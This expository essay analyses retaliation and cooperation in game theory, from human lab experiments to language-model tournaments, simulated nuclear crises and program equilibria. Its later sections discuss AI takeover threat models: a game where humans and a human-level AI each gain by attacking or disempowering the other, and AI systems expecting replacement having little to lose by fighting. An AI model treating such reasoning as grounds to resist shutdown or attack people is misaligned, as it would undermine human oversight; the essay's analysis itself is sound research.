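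People also cooperate more when they stand to gain more from it. *Winners don't punish* reports an experiment at Harvard by Dreber, Rand and colleagues in which each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. A player who cooperated paid 1 unit to give the other either 2 or 3 units, depending on the session. A player who defected took 1 unit from the other. People cooperated in 21% of their moves when the benefit was 2 units and in 43% when it was 3.

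Lasting cooperation is theoretically possible in both games at this value of δ, so the threshold alone cannot explain why one game produced twice as much cooperation as the other. A likely reason is that cooperating was riskier in the first game. Suppose every partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, and that games last four rounds on average.

| Expected total payoff to | Benefit | against tit-for-tat | against a constant defector | Better choice if tit-for-tat players exceed |
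|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2/3 of partners |
| Constant defector | 2 | 3 | 0 | |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 8 | −2 | 1/3 of partners |
| Constant defector | 3 | 4 | 0 | |

When the benefit is 2, starting with cooperation is worthwhile only for someone who expects most partners to do the same, but when it is 3, expecting a third of them to cooperate is enough.

Engle-Warnick found a similar difficulty in a game he called Hawk–Dove. Since V was 180 and C only 60, the payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma. With an 80% chance of another round, players would have earned more from tit-for-tat than from always playing Hawk only if more than two-thirds of their partners also played tit-for-tat. About half of the 44 players opened their first match with Hawk, and Hawk became more common over the session. In three of the four sessions, players were more likely to choose Hawk if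 their opponent had just done so, which again suggests tit-for-tat.

In *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007) found that people playing 40-round games with fixed partners also cooperated less when one player's payoffs were lower than the other's. The disadvantaged player was more likely to defect after both had cooperated. In Hall and colleagues' tournaments, by contrast, the stronger animal broke up sharing because it could gain more by fighting.

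When people fail to cooperate, it is hard to tell whether they distrust the other player or misjudge the consequences of their own choices. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) tested how well people respond to a threat they know is real. They ruled out distrust by telling people that they were playing against robots that used permanent retaliation. They also varied δ, so that cooperation was the best choice in some games but not in others.

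### Costly punishment

Dreber and colleagues' main experiment is evidence against the idea that retaliation pays. In some sessions they gave players a third option, costly punishment, in which a player paid 1 unit to make the other lose 4. Across all sessions, with and without this option, 104 people each played about 24 matches against different partners.

The option made people more cooperative but did not make them richer:

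| Benefit of cooperation | Punishment available | Cooperative moves | Punishing moves | Implied average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 21.2% | none | 0.21 |
| 2 | Yes | 52.4% | 7.6% | 0.14 |
| 3 | No | 43.0% | none | 0.86 |
| 3 | Yes | 59.7% | 5.8% | 0.90 |

The last column follows from how often players made each move. A cooperative move adds 1 or 2 units to the pair's total, a defection only transfers a unit, and a punishment destroys 5. A few punishments therefore cancelled the gains from much more cooperation. Dreber and colleagues found no significant difference in average payoff with and without punishment. They noted that most earlier experiments, in which groups contributed to a common fund, had also found no increase in payoff, and that only one had found a clear gain.

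People who punished more earned less. The five highest earners in the sessions with the smaller benefit never punished anyone. High earners usually answered a defection with a defection, as tit-for-tat does, while low earners were more likely to answer with punishment. Punishment seldom restored cooperation and sometimes led to a series of punishments in return. A few people punished partners who had done nothing wrong.

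The high earners did retaliate, but only by withdrawing cooperation. The table shows how this differs from punishment when an opponent keeps defecting or attacking. It uses the game with the smaller benefit and the Hawk–Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4.

| Game | Response | Own payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with punishment | Keep cooperating | −2 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with punishment | Withdraw cooperation | 0 | 0 |
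| Prisoner's dilemma with punishment | Punish | −2 | −3 |
| Hawk–Dove | Yield | 0 | 2 |
| Hawk–Dove | Fight back | −1 | −1 |

Withdrawing cooperation hurts the defector and helps the victim, whereas punishing hurts the defector more but leaves the victim no better off than cooperating would have. Fighting back in the Hawk–Dove game is like punishing, because the victim gives up 1 to make the attacker lose 3. The success of people who played something like tit-for-tat at Harvard is therefore poor evidence that a Retaliator would do well against Hawks.

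The failure of punishment is not strong evidence against the Retaliator either. Players at Harvard could hurt a defector for free by defecting in return, so punishment was worthwhile only if it achieved more than defecting did. A Hawk's opponent lacks that option and can only yield or fight.

The comparison between individuals also has weaknesses. Dreber and colleagues addressed the possibility that punishers were unlucky in their partners by comparing how people responded after a partner defected. But people may punish mainly partners who keep defecting, in which case bad luck could still explain part of the difference. A causal test would have to assign people at random to punish or not.

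Those who never punished may also have benefited from others' willingness to punish. Cooperation more than doubled in the sessions with the smaller benefit, and everyone could gain from this whether or not they punished. Doves among Retaliators benefit in the same way. A comparison within one group shows that people do better by leaving the punishing to others, but not how well anyone would do if nobody punished.

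Dreber and colleagues accepted that punishment might be worthwhile in longer games or with different payoffs. Their players could expect only three more rounds after any punishment. Punishing costs 2 units more than defecting, and returning to mutual cooperation gains a player 1 unit per round when the benefit is 2, or 2 units when it is 3. Punishment is therefore better than defection only if it raises the chance of restoring cooperation by at least 67 percentage points in the first case, or 33 in the second. At δ = 0.9, these thresholds would fall to about 22 and 11 points. Even then, punishment would not be worthwhile if it usually provoked more punishment.

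*If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) reports experiments based on the Snowdrift game that compared mild and severe punishments with the same cost to the punisher. The severe ones had a clear advantage only when people were very unlikely to cooperate without them.

Dreber and colleagues suggested that costly punishment might have evolved to establish dominance and force others to submit, rather than to promote cooperation. This would fit Clutton-Brock and Parker's evidence that dominant individuals did most of the punishing among social animals. In the Harvard experiment, however, the two players were equals, and either could punish the other back.

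### Stakes, injuries and inheritance

The players in these experiments had little to lose. Average earnings were about €5 in Bari, $17 in Oprea and colleagues' sessions and $26 at Harvard. In the four Hawk–Dove experiments whose payoffs appear above, the worst result of a fight was earning little or nothing that round, and nobody lost money they already had. People might yield even more readily if they could be seriously hurt, or might fight harder for something they needed.

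Players also could not disable an opponent, so the victim of an attack could respond whenever there was another round. These experiments therefore leave out the decisive first blow that defeats retaliation in the 1973 model.

Some apparent cooperation may not be a deliberate strategy. In *Resistance to extreme strategies, rather than prosocial preferences, can explain human cooperation*, Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2010) argued that people tend to avoid extreme choices in games where players contribute to a common fund. When the most selfish choice is to contribute nothing, anyone who avoids it will look generous. The same tendency could explain some of the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

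A laboratory session also replaces natural selection with learning. Players who earn little don't die out or reproduce less, but they may change their behaviour after seeing which strategies earn more. Oprea and colleagues' results show that such learning can lead people to the same mixture of strategies that selection would produce. But a tendency to fight back could lose money in a short anonymous game even if it helped people's ancestors, who met the same rivals for years and were known by reputation.

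## What artificial agents do in repeated conflict games

The programs in Axelrod's tournaments followed rules that people had written. Researchers have since studied programs that arrive at their own strategies. Some learn from their scores. Others are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which are trained on enormous amounts of text and play by writing responses to instructions called prompts.

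### Programs that learn from their scores

Simple learning programs often end up defecting against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If an opponent cooperates with probability q regardless of earlier moves, and T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, defecting scores 1 + q more per round than cooperating. A program that shifts towards whichever move has scored higher will therefore learn to defect, and so will its opponent. Reciprocity helps only against an opponent that responds to the program's moves, which programs rarely do early in learning.

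In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues had each program take into account how its own behaviour would change what the other learned, an approach researchers call opponent shaping. Retaliation then has an added benefit, since it can lead the opponent to learn to cooperate. Two programs of this kind learned to play tit-for-tat, whereas two simple learners, which did not account for this effect, did not.

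Anticipating how an opponent learns can also make exploitation possible. Chris Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that a later program of this kind learned Press and Dyson's extortion strategy when it faced a simple learner, although two copies of the program cooperated with each other. Something similar would probably happen in the Hawk–Dove game when V is below C. A simple learner that keeps meeting a Hawk would learn to yield, and a program that anticipated this would keep attacking.

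### Language models in evolutionary tournaments

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments that mixed language models with classical strategies. Six of them began with two copies each of ten classical strategies, one OpenAI model and one of Google's Gemini models. The classical strategies included tit-for-tat, permanent retaliation, win-stay lose-shift and a "Bayesian" program, which estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is playing and chooses the best reply. The seventh tournament kept only the Bayesian and random players, added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and began with four copies of each player.

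Every player met every other in each of five phases. After each phase, high-scoring strategies gained copies and the rest lost them. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. A match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The prompt gave the model this chance, the payoffs and the moves so far. It instructed the model to maximise its total score and to explain its reasoning before choosing a move.

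| Language models | δ | Gemini copies at the end | OpenAI copies at the end | Most numerous at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6), permanent retaliation (5) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 2 | 2 | Tit-for-tat (3) |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9 | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 2 | 2 | No change from the start |
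| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |
| The same, with a random player added in every phase | 0.9 | 3 | 2 | Bayesian and generous tit-for-tat (4 each) |
| The same two models and Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9 | 6 | 3 | Gemini and Bayesian (6 each), Claude (5) |

The clearest result comes from the tournament with δ = 0.25, where matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2% of its moves and ended with more than two-thirds of the population. The only other survivor was suspicious tit-for-tat, which also opens by defecting. At these payoffs, ordinary tit-for-tat needs a δ of at least 2/3 to resist invasion. At 0.25, it earns a total of 4 against another tit-for-tat player, while a constant defector earns 5.33 against tit-for-tat.

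GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves in that tournament and died out by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as a nearly pure cooperator, but their figures imply that it retaliated five of the six times an opponent exploited it and the match went on. Three matches in four ended after one round, before it could respond. Its elimination therefore shows what happens to retaliators when they rarely get a second round with the same opponent. Tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation died out in the same tournament.

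The other tournaments are harder to interpret, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each only once and small differences could decide how many copies of each strategy remained. With δ = 0.9 and the newer models, GPT-4o mini ended with more copies than Gemini, although it averaged 2.80 points per move to Gemini's 2.79. Payne and Alloui-Cros also suggest that a 25% chance of ending favours a stable mixture of strategies, since those populations barely changed. Rounding may explain much of this stability, because under their rules a strategy with two copies normally stayed at two unless it scored about 12% above or 13% below the average.

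### Which models retaliated and which forgave

The models' responses to the previous round are better evidence about retaliation than the final numbers, because they come from thousands of moves. The next table shows how often each model cooperated after each outcome.

| Model and tournament | After both cooperated | After the opponent exploited it | After it exploited the opponent | After both defected |
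|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, δ = 0.9 | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, δ = 0.75 | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, with Claude | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, δ = 0.9 | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, δ = 0.75 | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

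At these values of δ, all three models were conditional cooperators, but none played tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player that has just defected against a cooperator always cooperates next. Gemini usually kept defecting in that situation, so it was closer to permanent retaliation with occasional forgiveness. It was also more willing than GPT-4o mini to defect as an experiment. These experiments worked badly against an opponent that retaliated permanently. Gemini averaged 22 points per match against that opponent, compared with 38 against win-stay, lose-shift. The size of the gap is uncertain because match lengths varied by chance and Gemini played only 20 matches against each.

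Claude 3 Haiku forgave so often that an opponent could have exploited it. If each model's response depended only on the previous round, a constant defector in the final tournament would average about 3.1 points per round against Claude, 1.9 against GPT-4o mini and 1.6 against Gemini, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Claude did fairly well because it faced few persistent defectors.

All three models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves in that tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that even Gemini recognised that its opponents were sophisticated and that cooperation would be worthwhile. A simpler explanation is that few players ever defected first. A model that cooperates 99% of the time after mutual cooperation will have a high overall cooperation rate against such players, even if it can't distinguish between types of opponent.

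Both GPT-4o mini and Gemini became more forgiving when the experimenters kept adding random players. After being exploited, Gemini cooperated 11% of the time instead of 3.4%, and GPT-4o mini 23% instead of 15.5%. A model gains nothing by forgiving a random player, since that player's next move doesn't depend on earlier ones. But forgiveness would help repair cooperation if the models mistook other players' retaliation for random defections.

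### What the written explanations add

The models produced 31,949 explanations, one for each move. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a random tenth of them. About 95% of Gemini's explanations and 76% of OpenAI's mentioned how long the match might last. With δ = 0.25, 146 of 148 Gemini explanations mentioned it. About three-quarters of each company's explanations discussed what the opponent might be doing.

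Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' explanations are part of how they decide, not justifications added afterwards. Their most persuasive evidence is that the models' choices sometimes followed from mistakes in their explanations. In one match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini calculated an average length of four rounds instead of 1.33 and then cooperated, which would have made sense in the longer match. GPT-4o mini once cooperated after stating that its opponent had always cooperated, although the opponent had just defected.

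They also found that OpenAI's models retaliated after 76% of defections when their explanation for the move discussed the opponent's strategy, and never when it did not. For Gemini the figures were 97% and 85%. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because an explanation for retaliating will nearly always mention what the opponent did, and one of the two models used to classify the explanations counted any reaction to the opponent's moves as a discussion of its strategy. A more direct test would be to change only the explanation and see whether the move changed.

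### GPT-4 and the refusal to take turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested five older models (GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B) on 144 games in which two players each choose between two moves. Each match lasted ten rounds. GPT-4 earned 87% of the highest possible score in prisoner's dilemma-type games, but 80% in games where the players wanted to make the same choice but disagreed about which.

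In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 began by cooperating but never cooperated again with an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving. The behavior is consistent with permanent retaliation, but also with exploitation, because the opponent never hit back. Each round earned GPT-4 10 points for defecting on a cooperator or 8 for mutual cooperation, so nine rounds of defection earned it 90 points, while forgiveness would have earned 72. GPT-4 defected from the start when the prompt revealed the opponent's plan in advance, but went back to cooperating when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

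GPT-4 did worse at coordinating. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose one of two options and get nothing if their choices differ. If the choices match, one option gives the first player 10 points and the second 7, and the other option does the reverse. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its 10-point option, so the choices matched only half the time. It earned 50 points over ten rounds, when taking turns would have earned it 85.

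GPT-4 correctly predicted the alternating player's moves from round five onwards but did not act on the predictions. When the experimenters had it predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns. The 195 human volunteers who played GPT-4 also coordinated more successfully and scored higher against this version. In the prisoner's dilemma, predicting first slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not change the volunteers' scores.

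The coordination result is more relevant to Hawk–Dove contests, where taking turns can also avoid conflict. A player that always insists on its preferred outcome resembles a Hawk, except that when two such players meet in Battle of the Sexes, they lose the prize without being injured.

### Chicken and games of attack

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compares language models on five games, including Chicken, the economists' version of Hawk–Dove. It describes Chicken as a game of brinkmanship in which both players do worst when both insist. The game may be hard for language models because, as *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) notes in reviewing earlier work, they have trouble with equilibria that require random choices. The Hawk–Dove mixture requires such choices if every player follows the same rule.

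Akata and colleagues set their models to give the most probable answer every time. In Chicken, two copies of such a model would always both attack or both yield, unless something in their prompts distinguished them. A varied population could still reach the equilibrium, with some models attacking and others yielding.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) gave models a choice between attacking and doing nothing in each period. He tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model, running 20 games per model in each condition. The best outcome was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being attacked while peaceful. This is the order of payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a Hawk–Dove game where V exceeds C. Any attack ended the game, so the victim could not retaliate.

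With two players and no stated end, 65% of games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period. The share was 42.5% when the players could exchange non-binding public messages. It was 100% when both players knew the game would last exactly ten periods, although these attacks came later on average. Game theory predicts attacks when the end is known, just as it predicts defection in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

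Adding a third player raised the share of games with conflict from 65% to 81.3%. Chupilkin connects this increase with the theory that a world of several powers is less stable than a world of two, but a third player also adds another possible attacker. If each player had attacked independently at the rate implied by the two-player games, 79% of three-player games would have had conflict.

These results support the general idea that restraint depends on what players expect to happen later, but they don't test a Retaliator, because the design makes retaliation impossible. This removes the main reason an attacker might hesitate.

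### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which players could retaliate. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games in pairs, as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played one of these games against a copy of itself. Each turn, both players simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

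Threats rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks, and after only 18% of those that reached the use of tactical nuclear weapons or beyond. The few successes involved players that had already shown they would carry out a threat. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession.

GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against the other models. It behaved much like a Dove among Hawks, and its opponents escalated once they learned that it would not respond forcefully. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for the full 40 turns, whereas two copies of Claude reached a decisive result in seven.

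Deadlines reversed the ranking. With a time limit, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games against the other models, and Claude's record fell from six wins in six games to two in six. GPT-5.2 often escalated sharply when it was about to lose, which its opponents failed to predict because of its earlier restraint. This resembles the behavior of animals that fight to the death because they have no later chance to breed. But Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they were part of.

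Every game in the simulation also had a winner, so two players that kept the peace could not both do well. The instructions may have encouraged aggression too, since they described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Payne's results are good evidence that these models could exploit an opponent's restraint, but weaker evidence that retaliation fails to deter when both sides can gain from peace.

### What the models already know

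Language models are trained on text that includes decades of writing on the prisoner's dilemma, and their explanations reflect it. When Gemini miscalculated the length of a match, its explanation for cooperating named tit-for-tat and called it nice, retaliatory and forgiving, which are Axelrod's terms. A model that retaliates may therefore be reproducing well-known advice, in which case its success is not independent evidence that the advice is good.

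Payne and Alloui-Cros give three reasons to think that the models were doing more than recalling the published literature. First, some opponents behaved randomly and others were language models, so no published match could have supplied the right moves. Second, models that had presumably been trained on the same literature played differently. Third, the models' explanations changed as they worked out what an opponent was doing. These points count against simple copying from old matches, but a model could still apply a general lesson to a new opponent. The literature also includes the lesson that cooperation makes less sense when δ is low, so Gemini's switch to defection could be an intelligent use of what it had learned from the literature.

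The Hawk–Dove game would make a better test, because tit-for-tat does worse there than its reputation suggests. A model that followed the standard advice to play tit-for-tat would keep losing to an opponent that alternates between attacking and retreating, while a model that worked out the payoffs would retaliate for longer.

Akata and colleagues disguised the game by labelling the moves with neutral letters, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls them blue and yellow. This removes the associations of words such as "cooperate" and "defect", but a model may still recognise the game from its payoffs. The second study also instructs the model to act as a human with limited ability to calculate, so it examines how well models imitate people rather than how they would play without that instruction.

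### Wording, stakes and new models

Prompts can change behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. According to *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Phelps and Russell found that GPT-3.5 partly adjusted its play when the prompt described it as altruistic or selfish. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), some GPT-4o players also cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin.

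The main studies differ in how well they guard against such effects.

| Study | Wording of the game | Variations in the prompt | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Neutral letters | Order, labels, units, cover stories and length | Models gave their most probable answer each time |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | The models' explanations name the game | Only the chance of ending | One run of each tournament |
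| Chupilkin | "Attack" or "do nothing" | Number of players, known end and messages | 20 games per model and condition |
| Payne | A nuclear crisis | Seven scenarios | 21 games in all |

Akata and colleagues have the strongest controls. GPT-4 and the one-time defector cooperated in the same round at most a tenth of the time under all but two wordings, both of which used coins as payoffs. GPT-4's unforgiving play therefore does not seem to depend on one unlucky prompt. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) deals better with chance, because each pair of players in its tournament meets 20 times.

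None of these controls gives the model anything to lose. An injured animal may die, and a laboratory volunteer takes home less money, but a payoff of −1 affects a model only because it is prompted to maximise points. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, a low score did reduce the number of copies, but the prompt described only the match. The experiments can therefore show how a model responds when told that fighting can lose it points, but not whether it would accept a real loss in order to retaliate.

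Results also differ between versions of a model. With δ = 0.75, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated in 47% of its moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 77%. GPT-4 did not change its play when the chance of another round changed in Akata and colleagues' tests, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its play greatly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports that cooperation varies by company and model generation.

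Payne sees strong parallels between the models' styles in the nuclear crises and in the earlier tournaments. GPT-5.2's restraint without a deadline resembles GPT-4o mini's cooperativeness. But GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when its matches became very short, while GPT-5.2 turned aggressive as a deadline approached. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model in the prisoner's dilemma, yet Payne describes Claude Sonnet 4 as a "calculating hawk" in the nuclear crises. Both the game and the model versions changed between the two studies, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the differences in behavior.

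## Which conditions would hold between advanced agents

Retaliation deters attacks only if the victim can survive an attack and hit back hard enough to matter. If the victim can retaliate only at a later meeting, it must also meet the attacker again and recognize it, and both sides must make few mistakes or forgive them. AI systems much more capable than today's might meet some of these conditions better than animals do, because people can copy such systems and let them read each other's code, but they might meet other conditions much worse.

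### Surviving a loss

The owner of an AI system can keep a copy of it elsewhere, so losing a fight may destroy only some hardware and recent work. In the Hawk–Dove game, this lowers C. If V = 2 and a backup reduces C from 4 to 1, each side gains 0.5 on average from an even fight and 0 from yielding. A victim that weighs each move afresh would then choose to fight back, so its threat to retaliate is credible. A Hawk still does badly among Retaliators, earning 0.5 per contest while they earn 1 from each other. Backups could therefore make retaliation work better, although a population of only Hawks and Doves would end up all Hawks at these payoffs.

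Other AI systems might have little to lose by fighting. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month is in much the same position as the fig wasps that fight to the death, since backing down would leave it almost no time to pursue its goals.

### When the first strike decides the contest

The 1973 simulation suggested that a deadly enough weapon would favour Hawk, and one change to the running example has the same effect. Let V = 2 and C = 4, and suppose that a victim cannot escape and that whoever strikes first wins with probability w. A Hawk among Retaliators then averages

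wV − (1 − w)C = 6w − 4.

In an even fight, the Hawk's chance of winning, w, is 0.5 and its payoff is −1, which is less than the 1 that Retaliators earn from each other. Hawks can invade once w passes 5/6, or about 83%. When w is 0.9, for example, a Hawk gets 1.4. Harsher retaliation could restore deterrence, but the damage it has to do, C, rises quickly with w. C would have to exceed 8 when w is 0.9, and 98 when w is 0.99.

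A player may also strike first because it fears the other will. Suppose each side chooses whether to strike or wait. If both wait, each gets 1, and if both strike, they fight on equal terms and each gets −1.

| Chance that a first strike wins | Payoff for striking a player that waits | Payoff for waiting and being struck | Waiting is better if the other side's chance of waiting exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
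| 50% | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| 60% | −0.4 | −1.6 | 30% |
| 80% | 0.8 | −2.8 | 90% |
| 90% | 1.4 | −3.4 | No chance is high enough |

At 80%, both sides prefer peace to striking a peaceful opponent, but each must be more than 90% sure that the other will keep the peace. At 90%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Nuclear states protect their ability to retaliate by hiding missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that advanced AI might find those missiles or shoot them down. They also describe a subtler first strike. If AI systems took over AI research and sped it up tenfold, the leader could make a decade of progress in a year, and its rivals might fall too far behind to respond.

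### Conflict between people and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model a conflict between humanity and a human-level AI system whose goals people do not share. Each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to destroy or permanently disempower it. If both ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0.

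The model predicts mutual attack because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Retaliation can't prevent this, because a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate. The model concerns systems roughly as capable as people, since a much weaker system could not win and a much stronger one would have little to fear from people. Similar strength usually helps a Retaliator, but here it gives both sides a reason to attack early.

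Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by law. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a bare right not to be harmed would do little, and that AI systems should instead have rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. According to *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument, all the security a bare right gives the AI comes from people giving up control. The AI would therefore doubt that people would honour the right, and a small shift in power could end the peace. Trade benefits both sides, so both have a reason to keep trading.

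Whether that is enough depends on how long the gains from an attack last. If an attacker gains only once, a long series of profitable trades can be worth more. But an attacker that permanently disempowers the other side can keep using the other side's resources. Trade then secures peace only if continuing it is worth more to the attacker than everything it could take. This could be true while AI systems need people to run power plants and make chips, but not once they can do that work themselves. Property rights might even help a hostile system buy the means for a later attack.

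Dependence also creates a problem of trust. Suppose each side needs the other so much that destroying it is worth 2,500 instead of 5,000. Attacking a peaceful opponent would then be a mistake, but attacking would still be the best response to an attack. Each side would keep the peace only if it thought the other was at least two-thirds likely to do so.

The model also treats humanity as a single player, but the company that built the system would probably decide whether to shut it down, and that company might hesitate for fear of falling behind its competitors. The system could also depend heavily on the company at first and much less after finding other places to run. Both factors would change the payoffs, so the numbers are better read as an illustration of how fear can lead to conflict than as an estimate of how likely conflict is.

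### Meeting again and knowing who attacked

Better alignment, meaning a closer match between an AI system's goals and people's, would not remove the need for cooperation between systems. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give an example in which two agents each choose the quality of half a service, from 0 to 7, and the whole is only as good as the worse half. Both agents care mainly about the overall quality, but each gets a small bonus for choosing lower than the other. If both choose 7, each gets 9, while an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. Each agent has the same incentive to go one lower at every level down to 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives them 2 each.

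Repeated interaction is the usual way to sustain cooperation, and software agents might meet each other very often. Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that this is a complete solution. "A nuclear war is fought only once," they write, and repeated games have too many equilibria for players to know which to expect. They also describe a model in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. As conditions gradually worsened, the group able to sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from everyone to no one.

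Frequent meetings do make it less important to catch every attacker. Suppose that a victim identifies its attacker with probability a, then retaliates permanently, and otherwise carries on sharing. Attacking at every meeting until caught earns V/(1 − δ(1 − a)) in total. This is no more than the total from sharing if

a ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

The victim has to identify the attacker only 11% of the time at δ = 0.9, but 67% of the time at δ = 0.6. The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot come back under a new name, but software can do that more easily than a songbird with a fixed territory.

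More meetings also mean more mistakes. Two agents that meet 1,000 times a day and mistake one meeting in 100,000 for an attack would have a false alarm about every 100 days. If they retaliated permanently, the first false alarm would end their cooperation. Agents that act quickly can also do a lot of damage before anyone intervenes. High-speed trading programs played a major role in the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% in a very short time.

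### Reading the other player's code

If agents can read each other's code, a player can respond to an attack before it happens. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this possibility in 2004, using an example that Conitzer and Oesterheld trace to the 1980s. Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma once, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing a move.

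Alice submits a program that compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Bob submits the same program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Bob switched to any other program, the texts would no longer match, Alice's program would defect, and Bob would get at most 1. Alice is in the same position, so neither can gain by changing programs. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, and it makes cooperation stable even though the players will never meet again.

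The same program works in the Hawk–Dove game if it shares with an identical program and escalates against any other. With V = 2 and C = 4, a player that submits a different program gets at most 0, by yielding, instead of the 1 it would get by sharing. This removes two of the Retaliator's weaknesses. The threat is credible because the program is fixed once submitted, and an attacker gets no free first blow because its code reveals the attack in advance.

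Agents that can read each other's code can still end up with worse outcomes, however. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that any pair of fixed moves that is an equilibrium of the ordinary game is still an equilibrium when players submit programs. Two programs that always defect are therefore in equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and a program that always escalates is in equilibrium with one that always yields in the Hawk–Dove game.

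Tennenholtz's program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the more realistic case of two communities that write slightly different versions. Such a mismatch leaves each player with P in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Hawk–Dove game it starts a fight, so two players who both wanted peace would get −1 each.

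One fix is for a program to look at what the other program does instead of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them. They don't need identical code, and they never cooperate with a program that defects. Two of them will cooperate with each other, rather than wait for each other forever, if they can search through long enough proofs. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, under which a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The theorem applies because a proof that both programs cooperate would make them cooperate.

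A simpler repair is Oesterheld's program, which cooperates 1% of the time without looking at its opponent and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, but each level has a 1% chance of being the last, so the process ends after about 100 levels on average. In the Hawk–Dove game, this program would behave almost like a Retaliator that knew its opponent's move in advance, and a Hawk would average −0.97 against it. The method works poorly with three players, because each simulation then starts nearly two more and the number keeps growing.

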